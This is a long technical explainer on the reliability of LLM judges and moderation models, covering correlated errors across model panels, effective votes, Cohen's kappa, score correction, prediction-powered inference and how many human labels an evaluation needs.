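Developers often try to cancel out one AI judge's bias by adding models from other companies and taking a vote. A vote removes only the mistakes that the judges don't share, and studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models share many mistakes.

### Why independent votes beat a single judge

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each juror answers a yes-or-no question correctly more than half the time, and the jurors make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right more often than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

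If three jurors are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such jurors, this rises to 90.1%. The effect reverses if the jurors do worse than chance. When three jurors are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

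If nine jurors are each right 70% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Real panels of language models fall between this extreme and the one where jurors err independently.

### The effective number of votes

To find out where a panel falls, researchers mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and then correlate the marks of two judges. The correlation, φ, is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives the variance of the share of wrong votes on a panel of k judges as

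ε(1 − ε)[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k,

where ε is each judge's error rate and φ is the average correlation between pairs. For n independent judges, the variance is ε(1 − ε)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18.

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes if φ = 0.391 |
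|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The panel can never be worth more than 1/φ independent votes, so even a thousand such judges would carry less information than three independent ones. Making the judges less alike would help more than adding new ones. If the correlation fell to 0.20, the same nine judges would be worth about 3.5 independent votes.

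### The study of nine judges

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel consisted of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, split equally among items with high, moderate and low human agreement. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference answer. The third dataset, AlphaNLI, instead asks which of two explanations fits a story better.

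Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The simulation accounted for some items being harder for all the judges. The last column of the table covers RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the right choice is known.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
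| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Dropping any one of six judges would have made the MNLI panel slightly more accurate.

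All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had made their errors independently, they would have been right on more than 99.9%. On the other 29 items, all nine chose the same wrong label.

Using judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and inferring each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap.

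People made more varied mistakes than the models did. Ten human labels for the same items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the reference standard is the majority view of the same annotators. If most of them misread a sentence the same way, their misreading counts as correct and the models' disagreement with it counts as a shared error.

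The contested items are the study's main weakness. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer, so it is questionable to count them all as errors. But the judges' errors were still correlated on clearer questions. The panel was worth 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on RewardBench. All nine judges favoured the first answer on RewardBench, but Kohli rules this out as the cause of the correlation because it also appeared on MNLI, which has no first answer.

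### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

Newer models have since superseded most of Kohli's panel, but other researchers have found correlated errors in much larger groups of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

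Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models. A developer who picks the strongest judge from each company may therefore get judges with very similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers they shared with that model counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions that model had missed.

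*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found similar correlations among newer models. In a group of 15 that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. By the formula, these 15 models are worth 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge without an answer key often has to solve the problem too.

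Chen also points out that no vote can select a correct answer that none of the models gave. In a wider comparison, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails.

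Panels with the same number of effective votes can differ in how often their majority is right. Suppose three judges review four posts. In one panel, all three judges are wrong on the first post, and a different judge is wrong on each of the others. In another panel, no judge is wrong on the first post, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In both panels, every judge is wrong on two posts and every pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation is zero and the formula gives three effective votes. Yet the majority is right on three posts in the first panel and only one in the second. A developer with labelled items should therefore check the panel's verdicts against the labels as well as calculate its effective votes.

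Asking the same model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports accuracy of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% for one, three and five votes from a small Qwen model. The errors were so strongly correlated (at least 0.94) that five votes were worth about 1.05 independent ones. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is old, and a current model would get fewer of these questions wrong, but consistency would still be a poor substitute for checking against an answer key.

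### When a panel still helps

The evidence in favour of panels mostly compares them with an average judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, summarise a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of smaller, more varied models agreed with people better than a single judge, showed less self-preference and cost less. Kohli accepts this result, because a panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one.

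Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences from 1 to 7. They measured bias as how far a judge's average score lies above or below the human average, so a strict judge and a lenient one can cancel out. Using three different models, with prompts and scales free to vary, reduced the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity compared with a single judge. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Going from one judge to two helped most, and going beyond three added little. Single toxicity judges had an average bias of only 0.16 points, so the absolute gain was small.

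A panel can also correct a judge's preference for its own work. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the same prompts and judge each other's answers, and calculated a separate set of Elo ratings from each judge's verdicts. They then trained a small neural network to adjust the verdicts, partly according to how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. The training target was the average rating from all ten judges, with no human labels.

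On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The gap between a judge's rating of itself and the other judges' rating of it, which had ranged from −21% to +56%, narrowed to between −15% and +4%. However, simply averaging the ten judges' original ratings, without any neural network, gave a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence for averaging than for the more complicated method. All these correlations are based on only ten rated models.

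The same experiment also shows the danger of training for agreement. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the adjusted judges agreed with each other even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than before the adjustment. The researchers call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that their method may strengthen a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

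These results are consistent with Kohli's if a judge's error has two parts, one shared by all the judges and one individual. For example, if the shared part contributes 4 to a typical judge's squared error and the individual part contributes 9, the total is 13. Averaging three judges reduces only the individual part, giving 4 + 9/3 = 7, and averaging nine gives 5. Adding more judges can't bring the error below 4. A single better judge whose individual part is only 1 matches the panel of nine, with an error of 5.

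Biases that differ between judges are the main distortion in averages over many prompts, such as Elo ratings, and a panel is good at removing them. But on individual items, the judges may all misread the same sentence. *SLMJury* found that using a jury had almost no benefit on individual verdicts. Its best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, while its best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and used a third of the compute.

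However, finding the best judge requires labelled items. A developer who has none can use two or three different models to avoid relying on an unusually bad one. If labels are available, testing each candidate first may show that the extra judges aren't worth paying for.

### Judges that share a model's view of itself

Agreement among judges can also hide a bias unrelated to factual mistakes. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models each complete a questionnaire about their own behaviour 30 times. The answers fell into five traits, such as caution and wordiness. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated these replies for the same traits, though none rated replies from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

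Models that described themselves as more responsive, which roughly means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, also tended to get higher responsiveness ratings from the judges (a correlation of 0.53). The correlation with human ratings was only 0.18. The judges had not seen the questionnaires, and differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the link with the judges' ratings.

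This early result appeared for only one of the five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for testing several traits. The human ratings were also noisier, which lowers their correlation with anything else, but correcting for noise raised the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.26. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive but not established.

If the effect is real, the judges and the models they rate may have learned the same idea of what makes a good assistant. Adding a fourth judge with that idea would make the panel look more reliable without bringing its ratings closer to human opinion. The problem would show up in a comparison with human ratings of the same replies, but not in a comparison of the judges with each other.

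### A second opinion before removal

In moderation, a second opinion often comes before a penalty. Meta's language models give theirs "before we take enforcement actions", according to a company statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Suppose a platform removes a post only if two models flag it. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of innocent posts that each model flags, the share that both flag is

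p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies this to the earlier example of 100,000 posts, 2,700 of which break the rules. Each model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The third row uses the correlation of 0.391 from Kohli's very different task, so it is only an illustration.

| Who must flag the post | Innocent posts removed | Violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 4,865 | 2,430 |
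| Two models with independent errors | 243 | 2,187 |
| Two models with a correlation of 0.391 | 2,050 | 2,282 |
| Two models with identical errors | 4,865 | 2,430 |

In the third row, the second opinion is still worth having because it prevents more than half of the wrongful removals, but it leaves about eight times as many as independent errors would. The remaining wrongful removals are of posts that mislead both models, and the tests on reclaimed slurs suggest that affectionate uses of an offensive word would be common among them. A second model may also misread sarcasm, humour and coded language, which the Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* names as things AI systems still struggle with.

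Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models in five families, on true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between one type of probe's errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

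The formula explains why the gain was so small. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%. A platform choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to which company made it.

A platform can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses the error if both accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent.

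### How much moderation models disagree

Moderation systems can share errors and still disagree about many posts. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that toxicity classifiers often disagreed even on examples where the human annotators were unanimous. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems (OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools, four general-purpose language models and Google's Perspective API) on the same artificial sentences. Each sentence combined a social group with a hateful phrase, and some included a call to action.

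According to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about class, education or personal interests. Verdicts on statements about Christians also varied widely. Mistral's moderation tool was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech.

These differences don't make the systems good second opinions for each other. Each tool may be applying a different definition of hate speech, and disagreement over the definition doesn't help decide whether a post breaks the platform's rule. When Majumdar and colleagues gave newer models the same written policy, the models agreed much more. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 on a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa for posts that Bluesky had moderated, and higher for the other posts.

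In their remaining disagreements, Qwen often considered a post safe that Gemma had labelled rude. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. A platform could send such posts to a human reviewer with both citations, to show which part of the policy is in dispute. But posts on which both models make the same mistake would never reach the reviewer.

### One error across a whole platform

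A platform that gives most reviews to one model loses the variety of its human reviewers. Suppose 5% of the human reviewers misread a rule, and the platform applies that rule to 10,000 harmless posts. Those reviewers wrongly remove about 500, and a user who appeals will probably get a reviewer who reads the rule correctly. A model that misreads the rule removes nearly all 10,000, and an appeal to a similar model is likely to fail for the same reason. The model could still be more accurate overall if it reads other rules more reliably.

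An image bank can then repeat the mistake on other copies of the same image, as happened with the political cartoon. Meta says its technology can detect the same content "millions of times, if necessary".

A central error is also easier to correct once someone notices it, because one change to the policy or the model can fix every future decision. When human reviewers decide similar posts differently, the conflict is a warning that a rule is unclear, and this warning is missing when a model makes the same mistake every time.

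Even if platforms use different models, their decisions may not vary much. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But if models make the same mistakes, an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to be rated fairly by the others. Similarly, a user wrongly banned from one platform could be less likely to get a fair decision on another.

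## Measuring the reviewer's errors against human labels

Comparing models with each other cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. To find one, a team needs items that people have labelled and a measure of how far the model's verdicts differ from those labels. Teams usually report the share of items on which the model and the human labels agree, a figure that is easy to misread.

### Agreement by chance

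Suppose people review 100 posts and mark ten as violations. A model reviews the same posts and also marks ten, but only three of them are posts that people marked. The model and the people agree on those three and on the 83 posts that neither marked, so agreement is 86%, even though the model missed seven of the ten violations that people marked.

Most of that agreement is luck. If the model had picked its ten posts at random, it would on average have agreed with people on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the posts. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the model covers:

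κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If people and the model had each marked half of the posts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

Real test sets can be just as lopsided. In SummEval, a set of news summaries whose scores appear in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), people gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. A judge that gave every summary the top mark would match a person's mark 89% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Showing Gemini Flash four graded examples raised its share of top marks from 39% to 80%. That increase alone would raise its agreement with people, even if the model became no better at spotting inconsistent summaries.

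*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. In one study, raw agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are, so the same model can have a different kappa on different sets of posts. Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If half the posts break the rules, its kappa is 0.85. If only 2.7% do, its kappa falls to 0.47, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and its raw agreement rises from 92.5% to about 95%. A platform should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside kappa.

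### Reliability and validity in 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, using about 541,000 verdicts. It measured the judges against human preferences on MT-Bench and against objectively correct answers on JudgeBench. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
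| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between the first two columns (34 to 41 points across all the judges), although the paper attributes the gap to it. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), chance agreement is about one in three, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaving out ties therefore probably raises these judges' agreement figures more than chance does.

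The last column matters more to a developer choosing a judge. On MT-Bench all 21 judges have kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, so they look nearly interchangeable. On JudgeBench the range is 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B drops from fifth place to twentieth. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at telling whether an answer is correct, so the two abilities need separate tests.

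A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if its verdict reflects what the test is supposed to measure. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study (0.992 out of 1), but it also had the strongest position bias and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so the paper recommends checking position bias whenever repeatability exceeds 0.95. All the tests were in English and used a single prompt for comparing answers. The researchers also switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so those models may do better in normal use.

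Some reliability statistics depend very little on how accurate the judge is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistent the items on a rubric are with one another. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts without any errors. A coefficient of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that Haiku is a mediocre judge, since a perfect judge would score almost the same.

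### Correcting a raw pass rate

A team that knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can remove the average effect of its errors from a score. Suppose a chatbot answers a share θ of questions correctly. The judge passes correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity and wrong answers at a rate of 1 − specificity, so the raw pass rate is

raw = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

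Solving for θ gives

true rate = (raw + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, one system's raw score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, and another's raw score of 0.72 becomes (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.70. The correction widens the gap between the two systems from 12 points to 20. This judge overrates systems that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones, so most systems look more alike than they are.

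The denominator, here 0.6, is Youden's J, the gap between the judge's pass rates for correct and wrong answers. If J is zero, no formula can recover the true rate from the judge's verdicts. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six older models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and users' votes as the reference standard. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals for the corrected win rates were 18 to 27 points wide.

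### How many human labels a correction needs

That uncertainty comes largely from the calibration set, the items that both people and the judge have labelled. A team can collect judge verdicts cheaply until their sampling error hardly matters, but it still has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. The variance of the corrected rate is then about

[(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²,

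where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the corrected rate of 0.50 in the example has a margin of error of 8.9 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels.

If people graded 200 of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, and no judge was used, the margin of error would be narrower, at 6.9 points. When the true rate is near 50% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction beats human labels alone only if sensitivity and specificity both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

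Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the human labels. It takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a random sample of answers from the same system. If the judge passes 60% of both the large set and the sample, and people pass 50% of the sample, the estimate is 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.50. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate weakly with the human scores, and uses the human labels alone when there is no correlation.

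The table gives margins of error for the example, calculated from the published variance formulas. The true rate is 0.50, and the supply of judge verdicts is unlimited.

| Method | 50 labels | 200 labels | 800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±13.9 | ±6.9 | ±3.5 |
| Score correction | ±17.9 | ±8.9 | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±12.1 | ±6.0 | ±3.0 |
| Tuned version | ±11.0 | ±5.5 | ±2.7 |

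Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the score correction in large samples. The score correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though the labels also provide a direct estimate of how often the system being evaluated is right.

The score correction works better when the labels come from a different system. Suppose the calibration set contains answers from last year's chatbot, which was right 75% of the time. For that chatbot, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, so the average difference between human and judge scores is zero. Prediction-powered inference would leave the new chatbot's raw score of 0.60 unchanged. The score correction would still return the true 0.50, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same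 for both chatbots.

A team with very few human labels may prefer a method that accepts a little bias in exchange for more stable estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates a system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. The method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to 30% when it also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

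Moderation needs more labels than grading because violations are rare. If 2.7% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 200 contains about five violations, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Sampling only the posts that the model passed finds even fewer. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, the model passed 92,705, of which 270 broke the rules. A team that checked 1,000 of the passed posts would find about three violations.

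### When the judge's error rates differ between systems

The score correction saves the most labour when a team labels one system's answers and reuses the judge's error rates for every later system. This works only if the rates are the same for each system. Suppose the judge in the example accepts more wrong answers from a related system, so that its specificity for that system is 0.6 instead of 0.7. If the system is right half of the time, its raw score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Correcting this with the original error rates gives (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.58, which is higher than the true score of 0.5.

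An unrelated rival that is also right half of the time gets a raw score of 0.60 and a corrected score of 0.50. The related system's undeserved lead is five points in the raw scores and eight after correction. More calibration labels for the rival's outputs would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which this problem reverses the result of a comparison. Fiedler tested two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The correct answers were known, so the models' true accuracy was available as a check. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

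| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Score correction, labels from Qwen only | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Score correction, labels from both | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen when it was actually ahead, with a confidence interval from −49 to −19. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Labelling both models' answers removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was ahead. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points just missed the true value.

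Family preference doesn't explain this case, because Mistral Large is unrelated to either model. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also passed only 75% of the correct answers from a model in its own family, compared with 98% of Qwen's. An unrelated judge therefore doesn't guarantee equal error rates across models.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology the difference was large and clear, so a developer who ran this check would have seen the problem in advance. In maths the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the systems were almost tied. The check can therefore give a team reason to reject a shared calibration, but it can't justify one on its own.

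Two large errors can also cancel when a judge compares two models. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores were 72% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. The difference between the two models was almost exactly right by luck, so someone who looked only at the difference would have thought Mistral Large was a good judge.

### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

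Tuned prediction-powered inference made 200 labels in the example as informative as 320. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how far such savings can go. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, then no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. In the example ρ² is 0.375, which gives the factor of 1.6.

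They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is correct at least 50% of the time but no more often than the system it evaluates. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two, however many verdicts it gives. A team that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

The limit arises because a strong system fails rarely, and a judge that errs at least as often makes too many mistakes of its own to identify those failures reliably. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. One judge catches all 100 failures but also rejects 100 correct answers, so it is right 90% of the time. Its ρ² is 0.44, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels. Another judge accepts every answer. It is also right 90% of the time, but it adds no information, so each human label is still worth only one.

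The theorem assumes that each answer is scored right or wrong, that people label a random sample of the answers, and that the method is unbiased without modelling which questions are harder. A similar limit holds for tuned prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities. The comparison between the judge's agreement and the system's score makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering. Where checking is much easier than solving, a judge can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

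In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age. It applies whenever a developer uses an older or cheaper model to judge a new frontier model.

A team can get around the limit by sharing a calibration set across systems if it assumes that the judge's error rates don't change between them. Without that assumption, Dorner and colleagues point out, the team has to estimate the judge's bias again for each system. High agreement with human labels doesn't help much, because a judge that is right 85% of the time can still score one system 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. It could then rank the two systems wrongly even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart.

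### Where the human labels come from

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, which is harder to defend when a model has helped to produce them. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades 200 answers, 100 of them correct. It wrongly rejects 10 answers and wrongly passes 30. If annotators see its verdicts before labeling the answers and accept half of each kind of mistake, its sensitivity measured against their labels rises to 0.95 and its specificity to 0.83. Correcting the raw score of 0.60 with these figures gives 0.55 instead of the true 0.50, so half of the bias remains.

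In an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people readily adopted a model's suggestions. They felt more confident with the suggestions but worked no faster. When the researchers used these assisted labels to evaluate the model, its F1 score for some categories was up to 0.56 higher than with labels from unaided annotators.

Crowd workers paid per item may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. The effect should be similar, but the buyer would not know which labels to discard. If the workers' chatbot is related to the judge model, the judge's errors will be scored as correct wherever the chatbot made the same ones.

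Some teams knowingly use models to fill gaps in the reference labels. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a test of code quality in which senior engineers scored 15 of 54 code directories and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. A judge tuned on 15 of the directories matched the reference scores for 80% of those 15, but for only 51.9% of all 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched just 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is plausible with so few examples. But the 15 were apparently the ones the engineers had scored, so the change from human to model labels could also have contributed.

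Correct human decisions can also be recorded as wrong labels in the test set. In a contract-review system that Wahi worked on, a program recorded a clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing from the data, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An automatic optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the system's prompt to make the system's answers match the labels. Research on judges' errors also has this weakness. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, some measurements include annotation by models, and no person audited the scoring decisions.

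Even careful human annotators disagree. If two annotators each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, independently, they agree on 82% of them. A judge that made no errors would agree with each annotator 90% of the time, and a judge could score higher against one of them only by sharing some of that person's mistakes. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore measures how reliable a single human grader is and treats this as the ceiling for a model. Its main criterion is the alternative annotator test, which checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person it would replace. Passing the test justifies replacing one annotator, but the annotators may all have misread the rules in the same way.

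Some questions, such as whether a joke is demeaning, may have no single right answer. A majority label hides whether human labelers voted five to none or three to two. A team that keeps the individual votes can report the AI reviewer's errors separately for clear and contested items.

A platform can't use past decisions, such as those Meta trained its models on, to measure how well a model applies a rule that changed last month. A platform that cuts its review teams therefore still has to pay some people to label new posts independently.

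### A procedure for a team

A team that wants to use a model's verdicts could measure its errors as follows.

1. Decide what the score is for and how small a difference would matter. With a judge like the one in the example and tuned prediction-powered inference, comparing two systems to within five points takes about 480 labels per system. Giving both systems the same questions usually lowers that number.

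2. Draw the items for labelling at random from each system's current output. If violations are rare, sample the flagged and the passed posts separately, and weight the results by how common each group is.

3. Have at least two people label each item without seeing the judge's verdict, any model's suggestion or the name of the system. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, but keep the original votes. Include some items that popular chatbots get wrong, because annotators who rely on a chatbot are likely to repeat its mistakes.

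4. Set aside part of the labels before anyone adjusts the judge's prompt, and use that part only for the final measurement.

5. Run the final version of the judge at least three times on the same items, and swap the order of the answers if it compares pairs. Report kappa, sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals.

6. Estimate each system's score by tuned prediction-powered inference from its own labels, and compare the margin of error with that of the human labels alone. If the judge barely narrows it, report the human result. Reuse another system's error rates only if labels for both systems show that any difference, once divided by J, is too small to change the decision.

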